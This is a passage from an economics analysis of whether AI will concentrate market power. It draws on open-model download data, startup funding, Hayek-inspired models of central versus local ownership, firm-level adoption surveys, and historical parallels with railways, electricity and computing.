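*Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) analysed 2.2 billion downloads from Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open-weight models, between June 2020 and August 2025. Its main comparisons count a download only if the model was less than a year old, to exclude software that keeps downloading old models automatically.

Before late 2022, Google, Meta and OpenAI together accounted for 40% to 60% of downloads. Then the release of Stable Diffusion, an image generator that anyone could download and adapt, led thousands of people to publish their own versions. Developers outside the top 20 went from about 20% of downloads to more than 50%. Downloads became less concentrated among models, developers and countries, but concentration began to rise again in 2025 as the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen together took about 14% of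 recent downloads.

| Origin of the model | Share of downloads since 2020 | Share for models created in the year to August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Unaffiliated individuals | 38.7% | 33.8% |
| International or online groups | 11.3% | 23.8% |
| China | 6.3% | 17.1% |
| United States | 27.5% | 15.8% |

The shares of the ten leading developers in the most recent year imply an HHI of roughly 460 to 570, or between 18 and 22 effective developers. That would be very competitive if each developer were a separate source of AI. But three of the ten, with 24% of downloads between them, specialise in repackaging other developers' models to run more efficiently, and many of those models come from the same few original developers. Counting the three separately is the same mistake as counting the hundred application firms separately. Longpre and colleagues can partly correct for this by crediting downloads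 to the original model's developer.

Downloads are also an imperfect measure of use. A hobbyist who tries a model once and a company that runs it for a million customers may each count as one download. The median downloaded model in 2025 was also small, with 406 million parameters, less than a two-thousandth of the size of Kimi K2. Many people can therefore run some AI model without anyone's permission, but the download figures are not evidence that they have an alternative to the leading systems.

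A startup can also have a model's parameters without knowing how the developer made it. Models with publicly available training data fell from 79% of downloads in 2022 to about 39% in 2025. Without that data, a startup can't easily rebuild the model or check what the developer left out. Ball and Hackemann report that Chinese models such as DeepSeek's refuse to discuss the Tiananmen Square massacre. A startup with the parameters can sometimes train such refusals away, which it couldn't do with a closed model, but it has to know about them first.

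### Where investors' money goes

A startup that wants to stop renting can use an open model or build its own. Building a frontier model costs billions of dollars, and investors have offered that much to very few companies. According to the data company Crunchbase, OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the driverless-car company Waymo raised $188 billion in the first quarter of 2026, out of about $300 billion of venture investment worldwide. OpenAI's $122 billion made the quarter exceptional, but it also meant that much of the money counted as startup funding went to companies that rent their models to other startups.

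Roughly 6,000 other companies shared the remaining $112 billion, an average of about $19 million each. That is enough to build a good application or adapt an open-weight model to a particular trade, but it is about 0.5% of what training a leading model would cost, so nearly all of these companies will have to keep using models built by others.

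## Whether AI favours large organisations or small ones

A company can gain a great deal from AI that it rents. If small companies gain more than large ones, most industries could keep many independent firms even though very few companies build the leading models. If large companies gain more, industries such as retail and insurance could become more concentrated even if AI developers compete hard with one another. Much of the economic debate about this goes back to an argument about socialism.

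### What Hayek thought a planner could never know

In the 1930s, the economists Oskar Lange and Abba Lerner argued that a planning board with enough information could run an economy efficiently by setting prices and production targets. Hayek's 1945 argument about scattered knowledge was a reply to them. He conceded that a committee of experts might be the best place to collect scientific knowledge, but he did not think this was true of the local knowledge that businesses also need.

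Hayek argued that statistics lose this kind of knowledge. To add up a country's coal stocks for a central office, someone has to treat a tonne at the port and a tonne in a flooded yard as the same thing, though the difference may be all that matters to a factory that needs coal tonight. The knowledge also goes out of date. A planner could keep to one good plan if nothing ever changed, but because things change every day, Hayek wanted to leave decisions to the "man on the spot".

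People also know things they cannot explain. A good baker can feel when dough is ready but may be unable to write down a rule for it. Economists call this tacit knowledge. Ide and Talamàs (2025) point out in *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* that it has traditionally made experts a bottleneck, since each can be in only one place at a time.

The headquarters of a company with a thousand shops lacks local knowledge, as a central planning board does, though on a smaller scale. Hayek's argument therefore also suggests a limit to how large a company can grow before the harm from this ignorance outweighs the benefits of coordination.

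### How AI could move decisions to headquarters

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, argue that AI could raise this limit substantially. AI makes local knowledge transferable, because a model can learn what experienced employees do from sales records, recorded calls and sensor data, even if those employees could never explain it. A company can then run as many copies of the model as its computers allow. AI also lets headquarters process far more information. Human managers can attend to only a few things at a time, while the models of 2025 could already take in hundreds of pages at once.

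Their model has a headquarters and two managers, each of whom works with one asset, such as a café. The three first settle who owns the cafés. Each then puts in effort that no contract can specify, such as learning what the neighbourhood likes to eat. Finally, they bargain over the proceeds. A manager who owns her café can threaten to run it alone, so she gets a larger share and has more reason to make the effort. She cannot make that threat if headquarters owns the café.

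The result depends on two numbers. The coordination gain, λ, is how many times more valuable extra effort becomes when headquarters directs both cafés together, and is at least 1. Local autonomy, α, is the share of the value of a manager's extra effort that she could still obtain without headquarters, and lies between 0 and 1.

To divide the proceeds, the model takes every order in which the three could join the business and averages what each adds on arrival (economists call this the Shapley value). In one order out of six, a manager arrives to find only headquarters there. In half of them she arrives before headquarters and has to rely on her own café. In the remaining third she arrives last, and ownership makes no difference because the full team has both cafés anyway. Let extra effort be worth 1 when she works with headquarters on one café. The part of her reward that depends on ownership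 is then:

headquarters owns the cafés: λ/6

managers own the cafés: 1/6 + α/2

She has more reason to work under central ownership if λ/6 is the larger, which means:

λ > 1 + 3α

Headquarters always has more reason to work when it owns the cafés, so if the condition holds, all three put in more effort under central ownership and the business as a whole does better. When α is 0.2, the condition requires λ to exceed 1.6.

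This condition is sufficient but not necessary, so a business that fails it may still be better off under central ownership. If λ is 1.5, for example, the managers have slightly less reason to work under central ownership, but headquarters has more, and the total may be higher if headquarters' effort matters enough.

Hayek's case is a version of the model in which managers cannot transfer their knowledge. Headquarters can buy the ovens, but it cannot use them without someone who knows how to run the café. Owning the ovens therefore gives headquarters no more reason to work, and it takes away the managers' fallback, so local ownership is always better. If AI can copy the knowledge, headquarters can own that too, and the test of 1 + 3α applies again.

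Headquarters also needs the capacity to use what it learns. With *N* managers, of whom it can deal with only *K*, central ownership is better if:

λ > (*N*/*K*) × (1 + α(*N* + 1)/(*N* − 1))

Suppose there are ten managers and α is 0.2. If headquarters can deal with five of them, the threshold is about 2.49. If AI lets it deal with all ten, the threshold falls to 1.24. Coordination that made effort one and a half times as valuable would fail the test before AI and pass it afterwards. (This condition too is only sufficient.)

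Much of that fall comes from a strict assumption. When headquarters owns a café that it has no capacity to deal with, the model gives the two of them nothing for working together there. A real chain could leave the café alone and let its manager carry on. If effort there were simply worth what it is without coordination, the condition would become:

λ > 1 + (*N*/*K*) × α(*N* + 1)/(*N* − 1)

The threshold would then fall only from 1.49 to 1.24. AI would still favour headquarters, but by much less.

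The model also rules out deals between two managers that exclude headquarters. Independent shops make such deals all the time at market prices, which were Hayek's alternative to central direction. If the model allowed these deals, managers who own their cafés would have better alternatives to an agreement with headquarters, and the case for local ownership would be stronger.

### Cookies, supermarkets and the limits of central control

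In the 1980s, Mrs. Fields Cookies ran its shops from headquarters through an expert system, a program that applied rules taken from experienced people. The system forecast how many customers would come and told each shop when to mix dough, which varieties to bake, whether to call in extra staff and when to hand out free samples. Debbi Fields, the co-founder, said a manager's job was "to execute the plan – not to plan".

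Walmart did something similar on a larger scale. From 1987 a satellite network showed its head office what every shop was selling. By 1991 another system was generating each shop's orders automatically, and managers at head office decided what each shop would stock. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig suggest that Walmart's analysts can now know more than a local shopkeeper about a customer's loyalty to peppermint ice cream.

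These cases are good evidence that headquarters can take over decisions Hayek expected to stay local, since it happened with technology far weaker than today's. They are weaker evidence about how often this succeeds, because Brynjolfsson and Hitzig do not compare them with chains that tried the same thing and failed. The paper also cites rising concentration in industries that spent heavily on earlier information technology. Its example of a modern AI model in charge is less impressive, because the small shop that Anthropic let a model run in 2025 did not make a profit. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect later versions to do better.

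Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept that some decisions will stay local. People may remain better at reading a customer's face or handling rare situations on which there is little data. A rover on Mars has to act by itself because signals from Earth take minutes to arrive. Local managers may also do better when a company has to react quickly to unexpected events. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig think these exceptions will cover a shrinking part of the economy as AI improves. Legal limits need not shrink in the same way, because a legislature can require a human doctor or judge to make certain decisions however capable AI becomes.

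### Why the same technology could help the café

The economist Avi Goldfarb argues that knowledge can also flow outwards. He points out in *Artificial intelligence and decentralization* that much of the tacit knowledge in a franchise is already at headquarters, which knows about marketing and supply chains. The franchise manual spells out the local routine. A restaurant owner with a capable AI could forecast demand, manage stock and study customers without a franchisor. In the model's terms, AI would raise α.

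Goldfarb also expects AI to give individuals abilities that used to require whole departments. He cites an experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues in which individuals with AI matched teams without it in an innovation challenge. But large companies will have AI too, so a lone founder will compete with teams that use it. In *Generative AI Fuels Solo Entrepreneurship, but Teams Still Lead at the Top*, Kim, Kang and Song (2026) cite the same experiment as a sign that teams may be better placed to benefit from AI.

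The answer may depend on whether AI only advises people or also works by itself. In Ide and Talamàs's model, an AI that can only advise helps the least knowledgeable people most, because it solves their hard problems without competing for their routine work. An AI that also works by itself mainly helps the most knowledgeable, who can hand their routine work to it. The model concerns people's incomes, not the size of companies, but it suggests that Goldfarb's restaurant owner would gain more from a good adviser than from agents that could run the restaurant without him.

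Small firms can also coordinate without a common owner. Goldfarb's examples are Shopify and Amazon's marketplace, which give small sellers logistics, payments and analytics but let them make their own business decisions. But the sellers depend on the platform's terms, much as startups depend on the suppliers of their models.

He expects AI to spread quickly, as personal computers and mobile phones did. ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months, and by late 2024 about 40% of American adults under 65 used generative AI. This part of his argument assumes that several models keep competing, which would limit any developer's ability to centralise power through its platform. If only one developer survived, a café owner who used AI to do without a franchisor might come to depend on that developer instead.

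Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has predicted a one-person, billion-dollar company. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig mention it among the forces for concentration, while Goldfarb says it could equally be radical decentralisation. Whether such companies would concentrate power depends on what they replace. A thousand of them competing with one giant employer would spread decisions over more owners. But if one of them took over the business of a company with a thousand employees, one person would make decisions that many people used to have some say in.

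Brynjolfsson and Hitzig agree that headquarters' knowledge could move outwards and make local ownership workable where it was not before, but they argue that strong interdependence, with λ high and α low, would still favour the centre. In slides for a workshop that September, Hitzig and Brynjolfsson (2025) also cited evidence that a single AI agent often outperforms a complicated group of agents. That evidence concerns the models of 2025, and it has little to do with ownership, because one company can own many agents.

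Their answer is right if AI leaves α low, but Goldfarb argues that AI may raise it. The table extends the example of ten managers to a case where AI doubles headquarters' capacity and raises α from 0.2 to 0.8. It gives the value of λ above which central ownership is sure to be better.

| | Before AI (*K* = 5, α = 0.2) | AI helps headquarters only (*K* = 10, α = 0.2) | AI helps both (*K* = 10, α = 0.8) |
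|---|---|---|---|
| Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's condition | 2.49 | 1.24 | 1.98 |
| Same, but neglected cafés carry on as before | 1.49 | 1.24 | 1.98 |

In the first row, AI makes the test for central ownership easier to pass even when it helps the managers a great deal, while in the second row it makes the test harder to pass. A detail about neglected cafés reverses the result, and AI may also change λ. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig do not estimate λ or α for any industry, so choosing between their view and Goldfarb's requires evidence of what companies are doing.

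### Large companies use AI more

Official surveys show that large companies are much more likely to use AI than companies overall. Kommersant's *ИИ играет по-крупному*, a November 2026 article on an OECD report, says that 52.1% of companies with at least 250 workers used AI in 2025, compared with 20.3% of all companies. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, expects more than 80% of large companies and about 45% of all companies to use it by 2030 unless governments do more to help. The gap would then widen from 32 percentage points to about 35, but the ratio between the two rates would fall from 2.6 to about 1.8.

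The gap is smaller in the United States. Poleg's *AI adoption by firm size* charts Census Bureau data up to August 2026, when about a fifth of the smallest firms and more than a third of the largest reported using AI. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) found that AI use grew between December and May among firms with at least 20 employees but did not change significantly among smaller ones, which suggests that small firms were not catching up.

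These figures partly reflect how many people each firm employs. Suppose every worker has a 5% chance of using AI, whatever the size of the firm. The chance that at least one person in a firm of four uses it is 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 19%. In a firm of 250 it is almost 100%. A large firm is therefore more likely to answer yes even if its workers use AI no more than anyone else's. Allen (2026) makes this point in a Federal Reserve note, *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, and concludes that adoption rates alone can't show whether AI is helping large firms pull ahead or small ones compete. Allen also finds that the very smallest firms use AI more than their size would predict, perhaps because many of them are young.

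How deeply companies use AI may matter more than whether they use it. The European Central Bank surveyed about 6,000 firms in 12 countries in 2025. According to Cyprus Mail's *Euro area firms embrace AI but deep adoption still limited* (2026), about 70% used AI to some extent, but only 7% described their use as significant. Larger and younger firms were ahead, as were venture-backed and listed firms, while family businesses lagged. Small firms were also more likely to consider AI irrelevant to their work.

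Small businesses with more support can adopt AI at much higher rates. In August 2026, Goldman Sachs surveyed 2,473 former participants in its training programme for small businesses, and 86% of them used AI, according to The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026). This suggests that size alone doesn't keep small firms from using AI, although people who sign up for a business course aren't typical, and only 15% of the businesses had fully built AI into their core operations. In the European survey, firms that used little or no AI most often blamed a lack of skills, which training could partly fix.

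### Whether companies that use AI grow faster

Companies that use AI heavily also tend to be doing well. In the European survey, they expected faster sales growth and more investment than other firms. They also expected to raise their prices by about 0.85 percentage points more than firms that didn't use AI. Either better products or greater market power could explain this. The survey found no significant difference in productivity between users and non-users overall, though users in technology industries were more likely to report high productivity.

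American data show a similar pattern. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, found that firms using AI in more parts of their business performed better commercially. This is a correlation, and the causation could run the other way, since a successful company can more easily afford to experiment. Most firms that used AI were still at an early stage, with 57% using it in no more than three business functions, such as marketing or IT.

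Babina and co-authors (2024) found that American companies that invested in AI grew faster in sales, employment and market value, mainly because they developed more new products. But the study covered the years before ChatGPT, when a company that wanted AI usually had to hire specialists to build it, which favoured companies with money and plenty of data. A firm can now rent a far better model for a monthly fee, so the advantage of size may have shrunk, and the study's results are a poor guide to which firms will gain from now on.

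### More new companies, and smaller ones

The best evidence for Goldfarb's side comes from new businesses. *Prompted to Start* (Bena, Bian and Giannetti, 2026) compares American industries before and after generative AI became widely available in 2022. It measures each industry's exposure to AI by how often people asked Anthropic's Claude for help with the tasks that workers in that industry do. Startup formation rose 20% in highly exposed industries relative to less exposed ones. Many of the new companies appeared in places with little venture capital and few specialised workers, which suggests that founders needed less of both.

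Anthropic's data came from December 2024, two years into the period, so an industry could score highly for exposure partly because AI startups were already flourishing there. This is less of a worry because older measures of exposure rank industries in much the same order.

Founders in China responded in a similar way. *AI as "Co-founder"* (Cai, Gu and colleagues, 2025) used more than 12 million company registrations from 2021 to 2024 to compare areas of about five square kilometres where someone had filed an AI patent before 2020 with other areas of the same city. After ChatGPT came out, the areas with AI patents gained about 51,000 extra new companies a quarter, or 6% of all new companies in the country. Small companies accounted for the whole increase, and registrations of large ones fell. More of the founders were starting their first business.

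Applications to start one-person firms in the United States have risen by more than 20% since early 2025, according to Axios' *Nasdaq sees AI behind solo founder boom* (2026). But these are only applications, and many of the firms may never have a customer.

Kim and colleagues studied 160,143 products launched on Product Hunt, a website where people present new software and users vote for what they like. Launches rose by 40% between 2022 and 2023. By 2025, launches by solo founders had grown nearly 90% more than launches by teams, and the shift was largest in fields where teams had been the norm, such as financial technology. But 97% of the solo products had no update within a year, up from 95%. Teams' share of the daily top ten rose from 50% to 53%, and teams of five or more gained the most.

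A day's votes are a rough measure of quality, and a team of five has more friends to ask for votes than a solo founder. Solo founders also took 47% of the top places, which is a lot for people competing with whole teams. AI seems to have made it much easier for one person to launch a product, but no easier to beat a good team.

Small companies can also grow without hiring many people. *Generative AI and Entrepreneurship* (Gupta, Qian and colleagues, 2026) followed 94,789 American startups founded before ChatGPT. A startup whose tasks were all exposed to AI would have cut its staff by 8%, which implies a cut of about 2.5% for one with average exposure. The more exposed startups nevertheless produced more code, were more likely to reach the top quarter for sales and raised further funding sooner. In markets with more exposure, the number of new startups rose by 6% while the average startup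 became 4% smaller, so total employment hardly changed.

Bena and colleagues found a 7% rise in employment, but they counted only firms in their first two years, whereas Gupta and colleagues also included job losses at older startups. Both studies found that AI has led to more companies with fewer people in each. That spreads ownership more widely, although some of the junior employees who lost their jobs ended up in worse-paid ones.

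Cai and colleagues conclude that generative AI may reduce market concentration. Their data show who registered a company but not who won the customers, and the number of companies can rise a great deal without affecting the leaders. Suppose that four firms have 20% of a market each and 200 small firms have 0.1% each. The HHI is:

4 × 20² + 200 × 0.1² = 1,600 + 2 = 1,602

If the number of small firms doubles to 400 and they share the same 20% of sales, the index falls to 1,601. The new firms would have to take sales from the four leaders to lower the index noticeably.

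## What earlier general-purpose technologies did to market concentration

New firms can take decades to displace old ones, so today's data on startups cannot show AI's long-run effect on the economy. Railways, electricity and computers have been around long enough to judge. Each created an industry that supplied the technology and changed a much larger economy that used it, and concentration often differed between the two. By the early 1930s, for instance, a few holding companies controlled most of America's electricity, but many thousands of independent factories used it to run their machines.

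### Railways

According to Fortune (2026), the United States had three separate booms and busts in railway construction between 1869 and 1896. Spending peaked in the early 1870s at $400 million a year, or nearly 5% of GDP. Hundreds of companies entered the business, and some built parallel lines between the same cities. After the panic of 1893 alone, companies that owned about a quarter of the country's track went bankrupt. According to Kshirsagar's *Why the GenAI Infrastructure Boom May Break Historical Patterns*, seven financial groups controlled two-thirds of the mileage by the early 1900s. J. P. Morgan's syndicate, for example, combined bankrupt lines into the Southern Railway.

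A bust can remove competitors even though no track disappears. Suppose a railway has borrowed $50 million at 6% to build its line, so it owes $3 million a year in interest. Traffic slumps, a rival cuts its rates, and the railway's income after running costs falls to $1.5 million. It goes bankrupt, but the line is still worth running. A newcomer who wants a return of 6% would pay up to:

1.5 / 0.06 = 25 million dollars

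The rival can pay more, because buying the line would also end the price war. If that is worth another $1 million a year, its limit is:

2.5 / 0.06 = 41.7 million dollars

Unless somebody forbids the sale, the bankrupt line will probably go to the competitor it was built to challenge.

Tom Wheeler, a former chair of the US Federal Communications Commission, warns in *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger* (2026) that a railway-style bust in AI could let dominant firms absorb their rivals unless regulators act first. The scale of the investment makes the comparison reasonable. Prospect's *AI’s railroad to corruption* cites an estimate by the economist Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh that spending on American data centres from 2025 to 2032 will equal 3.63% of GDP a year. Spending on the railways was 2.24% of GDP a year between 1870 and 1890.

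Fortune reports that until recently investors thought AI was safer than the railways because Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta and Amazon were paying for much of the construction out of their profits. AI companies now borrow heavily too, and Persuasion's *An AI Crash Is a Real Possibility* puts their new debt in 2026 at $570 billion. A specialised developer could still run out of money, and the four companies' profits would help them buy it, which makes Wheeler's outcome more likely if a bust comes. Kshirsagar expects AI chips to last one to three years, so a newcomer would also find fewer bargains than after a railway bust.

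National figures understate the power that the railways had. If the seven groups were of equal size, each had about 9.5% of the mileage, and together they contributed this much to the Herfindahl-Hirschman index:

7 × 9.5² ≈ 630

The smaller companies that owned the remaining third of the mileage would have added little, so the total was far below the agencies' present threshold of 1,800. But a farmer in Iowa could not send grain to Chicago on a railway in Georgia, and many towns had only one line. Some railways charged more for a short journey from such a town than for a longer one between cities where they had competitors. Morgan also had interests in several of the groups, so the count of seven may be too high.

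Farmers still gained a great deal. The average charge for carrying a ton of freight one mile fell from nearly 2 cents in 1870 to less than 1 cent in 1900, although most other prices were falling too. Kshirsagar cites research by Richard Hornbeck and Martin Rotemberg, which found that railways raised productivity across the economy. Farmers with access to distant markets could specialise and buy machinery. They kept much of the benefit because railway companies charged by weight and distance, could not easily tell which farms were most profitable, and would have needed quite different skills to run farms themselves.

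Farmers owed part of this protection to politics. The Interstate Commerce Act of 1887 required reasonable rates and restricted the higher charges for short journeys, though Kshirsagar notes that the rules took nearly two decades to become effective. Farmers had a lot of votes because about half of American workers were still in farming in 1880, and even those with only one railway to carry their grain could help elect people who would regulate it.

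### Electricity

The first electricity companies were small. Thomas Edison's Pearl Street station in New York, which opened in 1882, served a few blocks, and a large city might have a dozen or more suppliers. Bigger companies had a cost advantage because different customers use power at different times. A company that supplies trams by day and lamps in the evening can use the same generator for both, while two separate companies need one each. Samuel Insull bought out his competitors in Chicago for this reason and then expanded across the country.

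Insull and others did so through holding companies, which exist to own shares in other companies. Someone who owned half of a holding company, which owned half of a second, which owned half of a third, which owned half of a local electricity company, could control the local company with this share of its capital:

(1/2)⁴ = 1/16

In practice, an even smaller stake was enough for control, because many shares carried no votes. By 1932 the eight largest holding companies controlled almost three-quarters of the privately owned industry. Insull's group collapsed that year. Kshirsagar puts investors' losses at more than $2 billion, or nearly $50 billion in today's money.

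Congress responded with the Public Utility Holding Company Act of 1935, which limited most holding companies to one connected regional system. The number of registered holding companies fell from 216 in 1938 to 18 in 1958. This broke up the national holding companies, but each household could still buy from only one company. State commissions set that company's prices, so customers depended on them for the protection a second supplier might have provided.

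Electricity spread quickly and widely among users. Jovanovic and Rousseau (2005), in *General Purpose Technologies*, date the electrification of American industry from 1894, when the typical manufacturing industry got about 1% of its mechanical power from electricity, to around 1929, when adoption levelled off. By then electric motors supplied nearly 80% of the power in factories. The average household price of electricity fell from about 16 cents a kilowatt-hour in 1902 to about 6 cents in 1929, while consumer prices overall roughly doubled.

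Many factories at first used one large electric motor to turn the shafts and belts that a steam engine had turned. The greater change came after 1915, when manufacturers fitted motors to individual machines and power grids reached more places. Factory owners could then arrange machines in the order of the work. A workshop that needed two horsepower could buy a two-horsepower motor and no longer needed a boiler, coal and someone to tend them.

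Small motors therefore gave small manufacturers something that only large ones could previously afford, much as rented AI models do now. But manufacturing still became more concentrated. *100 Years of Rising Corporate Concentration* (Kwon, Ma and Zimmermann, 2024) reports that the 100 largest manufacturers owned around 20% of the industry's assets in 1909 and over 50% by the 1970s. Large companies could buy small motors too, and they had other advantages, such as national advertising and their own research laboratories.

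### Computing and the internet

In the mid-1960s IBM had roughly two-thirds of the American computer market. That share alone would put the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, a standard measure of market concentration, above 4,000. The press called IBM's seven main competitors the "dwarfs". The Justice Department sued IBM in 1969 for monopolising the market and dropped the case in 1982.

By then IBM had unintentionally created a more serious threat to itself. To launch a personal computer quickly in 1981, it bought the processor from Intel and the operating system from Microsoft, which kept the right to sell the system to others. Companies such as Compaq soon made computers that ran the same programs. Dozens of brands competed fiercely and prices fell, but nearly all of them needed Microsoft's software, and most also depended on Intel's processors. A federal judge found in 1999 that Microsoft had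 held over 90% of the market for these computers' operating systems for a decade, which implies a Herfindahl-Hirschman index above 8,100.

The World Wide Web weakened Microsoft's position because a website worked on any computer with a browser. *The 6 Phases of the Death of the Open Internet* (Khoo, 2026) describes how Tim Berners-Lee and the research laboratory CERN let anyone use the web's technology without paying royalties. Thousands of internet providers opened, and starting a website cost little. Google and Facebook began as small challengers that could reach users without a telephone company's permission.

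As the largest internet platforms grew, they built closed services on top of the open network. Wheeler's Brookings essay *Governing the AI transition* (2026) argues that they used acquisitions and favoured their own products to keep out newcomers like those they had once been. In Google's antitrust case, a federal court found that the company handled about 90% of American web searches by 2020. Persuasion lists similar winners in cloud computing (Amazon and Microsoft), smartphone apps (Apple and Google) and social media (Facebook).

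The companies that carried the traffic consolidated too. The Telecommunications Act of 1996 was meant to make telephone and cable companies compete with one another, and the FCC took more than 100 regulatory actions to implement it. Several new local telephone companies went bankrupt between 2000 and 2003, and larger companies bought the networks of failed ones. Wheeler concludes that "scale won", since even AT&T, which the government had broken up, largely reassembled itself. But the fibre-optic cables remained in place, and Kshirsagar credits them with making streaming and cloud computing possible.

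IBM and Microsoft lost influence when people began to do more of their computing elsewhere, first on personal computers and then on the web and smartphones, rather than because a rival offered a better version of the same product. IBM still leads in mainframes, and Windows still runs most desktop computers. This is encouraging for those who fear a permanent AI monopoly, but each company was dominant for around two decades or more. Between 1965 and 2005, IBM gave way to Microsoft and Microsoft began to give way to Google, but in almost every year at least one company dominated an important part of computing.

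Falling prices didn't prevent concentration in computing. Jovanovic and Rousseau find that the price of information technology fell at least 100 times as fast as the price of electricity had. AI's price is also falling rapidly, which is good for users, but the history of computing gives little reason to think that cheaper AI will spread control of the technology.

The internet is also a mixed precedent for Konwinski's proposed research commons, because its open protocols made it easy to start a company but did not stop some of the new companies from becoming dominant.

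### A century of growing companies

Any three industries could be unusual, so Kwon and colleagues used tax records to study the whole American economy. Since 1918 the Internal Revenue Service has published yearly tables that group companies by size and give the number of companies in each group and their combined income. Tables based on assets began in 1931 and tables based on sales in 1959. The economists digitised these tables and estimated the shares of income, assets and sales that belonged to the largest 1% and 0.1% of corporations.

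The largest 1% of corporations rarely fills a whole number of size bands. If there are 500,000 corporations, the top 1% is 5,000, but the highest bands might contain 4,000 and the next one 3,000. The economists fitted a curve to how companies become rarer as size increases, and used it to estimate how much the largest 1,000 companies in that lower band owned. Adding the totals for the highest bands to a proportional share of the next band's total, a third in this example, produced almost the same trends. They could not calculate the Herfindahl-Hirschman index because it requires the size of every company.

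The top 1% of corporations owned 70% of all corporate assets in the early 1930s and 97% by 2018. The share of the top 0.1% rose from 47% to 88%. The top 1% also increased their share of sales, from 60% in 1959 to 80% in 2018.

| Average share of assets owned by the top 1% of corporations | 1930s | 1950s | 1970s | 1990s | 2010s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All industries | 72% | 74% | 85% | 93% | 97% |
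| Manufacturing | 67% | 70% | 85% | 91% | 95% |
| Services | 46% | 46% | 57% | 80% | 87% |
| Retail and wholesale | 49% | 44% | 54% | 74% | 86% |
| Agriculture | 33% | 36% | 31% | 41% | 47% |

The United States had 463,000 corporations in 1930 and 5.8 million in 2010, so the top 1% grew from about 4,600 companies to about 58,000. An economy in which 58,000 companies own nearly everything is not a monopoly and could still have plenty of competition. Adding many small companies can also raise the top 1%'s share, because the top 1% then includes more companies. Kwon and colleagues checked for this by following fixed numbers of companies, such as the largest 5,000, and found similar trends.

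The researchers say that their results do not measure market power. Profits as a share of sales showed no long-run trend, which would be surprising if most large companies had become monopolies. The Becker Friedman Institute's brief on the research, *100 Years of Rising Corporate Concentration* (2023), adds that output also grew faster in industries where concentration rose faster. A monopolist usually raises its price by selling less, so this suggests that many companies became large by producing at lower cost. Concentration also tended to be higher in industries with large fixed operating costs, which is consistent with economies of scale.

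The pattern also appears outside the United States. *Business Concentration around the World* (Ma, Zhang and Zimmermann, 2026) covers ten other advanced market economies. In those with sales data, the top 1% of firms typically made about 50% of all sales in the 1950s and about 80% by the 2010s. But the share of workers employed by the 1% of firms with the most employees stayed at roughly half throughout the twentieth century.

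A firm near the top therefore sells far more per worker than it used to, relative to the rest. If the same firms led on both measures, the top 1% would have gone from half of sales with half of the workers to 80% of sales with half of the workers. Their sales per worker would have been equal to everyone else's at the start and this many times as high at the end:

(80/50) / (20/50) = 4

Ma and colleagues suggest that automation may explain why large companies' share of sales generally grew more than their share of jobs, because a large company can spread the cost of new machinery over more output. In retail and wholesale, though, large chains increased their share of jobs almost as much as their share of sales. The economists think shops have so far had less scope for automation.

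### How much the technologies had to do with it

The timing gives some support to a technological explanation. Concentration rose first in manufacturing, and electricity changed factories more than shops. In shops and offices, which computers changed, it rose mainly after the 1970s. Ma reported in an earlier summary of the American research that the rise in each industry closely followed its spending on research and information technology.

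Electricity may have made later mass production possible, but most of the rise in manufacturing concentration came too late for electricity to be the immediate cause. The share of the top 1% in manufacturing rose only from 67% in the 1930s to 70% in the 1950s, then jumped to 85% by the 1970s, more than 40 years after electrification had levelled off.

Jovanovic and Rousseau found that more firms joined and left the stock market during the electrification and computer eras than in the decades between. They date the computer era from Intel's first microprocessor in 1971. New firms also invested more relative to established ones in both eras. A general-purpose technology therefore seems to open the economy to newcomers, at least for a time, which is consistent with recent studies of AI startups. But the stock market includes only a small minority of companies, and a firm may leave it because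 a larger one has bought it.

Mergers were common in both eras. In *Mergers as Reallocation* (2002), Jovanovic and Rousseau argued that takeovers helped spread new technology by moving factories and other assets to companies that could use them better. On that view, a wave of AI mergers could be a sign of progress. Another explanation is that companies merged to stop competing. The historian Naomi Lamoreaux counted more than 1,800 American firms that disappeared into consolidations between 1895 and 1904. Of the 93 resulting companies whose market shares she could trace, 42 controlled at least 70% of their markets.

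Electricity can hardly explain that first wave, since it supplied less than 5% of factories' power in 1899. Lamoreaux's explanation resembles the railway example. Companies with expensive new plants cut prices ruinously during the depression that followed the panic of 1893, then merged to end the price wars. Many of the mergers came after the Sherman Antitrust Act of 1890, but courts at first applied it to them inconsistently.

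The link between computers and concentration is better established. James Bessen found in *Industry Concentration and Information Technology* (2020) that spending on proprietary software, which companies develop for their own use, could account for most of the recent rise in American industrial concentration. David Autor and co-authors found in *The Fall of the Labor Share and the Rise of Superstar Firms* (2020) that the four largest firms in a typical retail industry increased their share of sales from about 15% in 1982 to about 30% in 2012. They argued that technology and tougher competition had shifted sales towards the most productive companies.

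Some arithmetic shows how software can favour large firms. Suppose a stock-control system costs $10 million a year to develop and run, and saves $50,000 a year in each shop. A chain with 1,000 shops gains:

1,000 × 50,000 − 10,000,000 = 40 million dollars

A chain with 100 shops would lose $5 million by building the system, so it doesn't, and its costs stay higher. But if a software company rents out an equally good system for $20,000 per shop, even a firm with one shop gains $30,000. Small firms can already rent AI, so Bessen's results may not apply to it.

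*Information Technology, Firm Size, and Industrial Concentration* (Brynjolfsson, Jin and colleagues, 2025) uses confidential Census data on individual firms. Companies that spent more on information technology per worker became larger and opened in more local markets. The effect on sales was greater than the effect on employment. Between 2004 and 2013, concentration rose faster in industries where this spending rose faster.

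To test whether success was causing the spending, Brynjolfsson and colleagues, like Bessen, used the share of workers in each industry who do their jobs sitting down. People at desks are more likely to use computers, so industries with many desk workers adopt them early for a reason unrelated to any one company's success. The results held up, but the method is imperfect because desk-based industries such as banking differ from others in many ways that could also affect concentration, including regulation.

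Competition policy is the main alternative explanation. Oxford Analytica's *More concentration, less dynamism may dampen US growth* describes 2019 research by New York University economists, who pointed out that Europe used the same technologies but did not see the recent American rise in concentration and profits. They attributed the difference partly to weaker competition policy and more intense lobbying in the United States.

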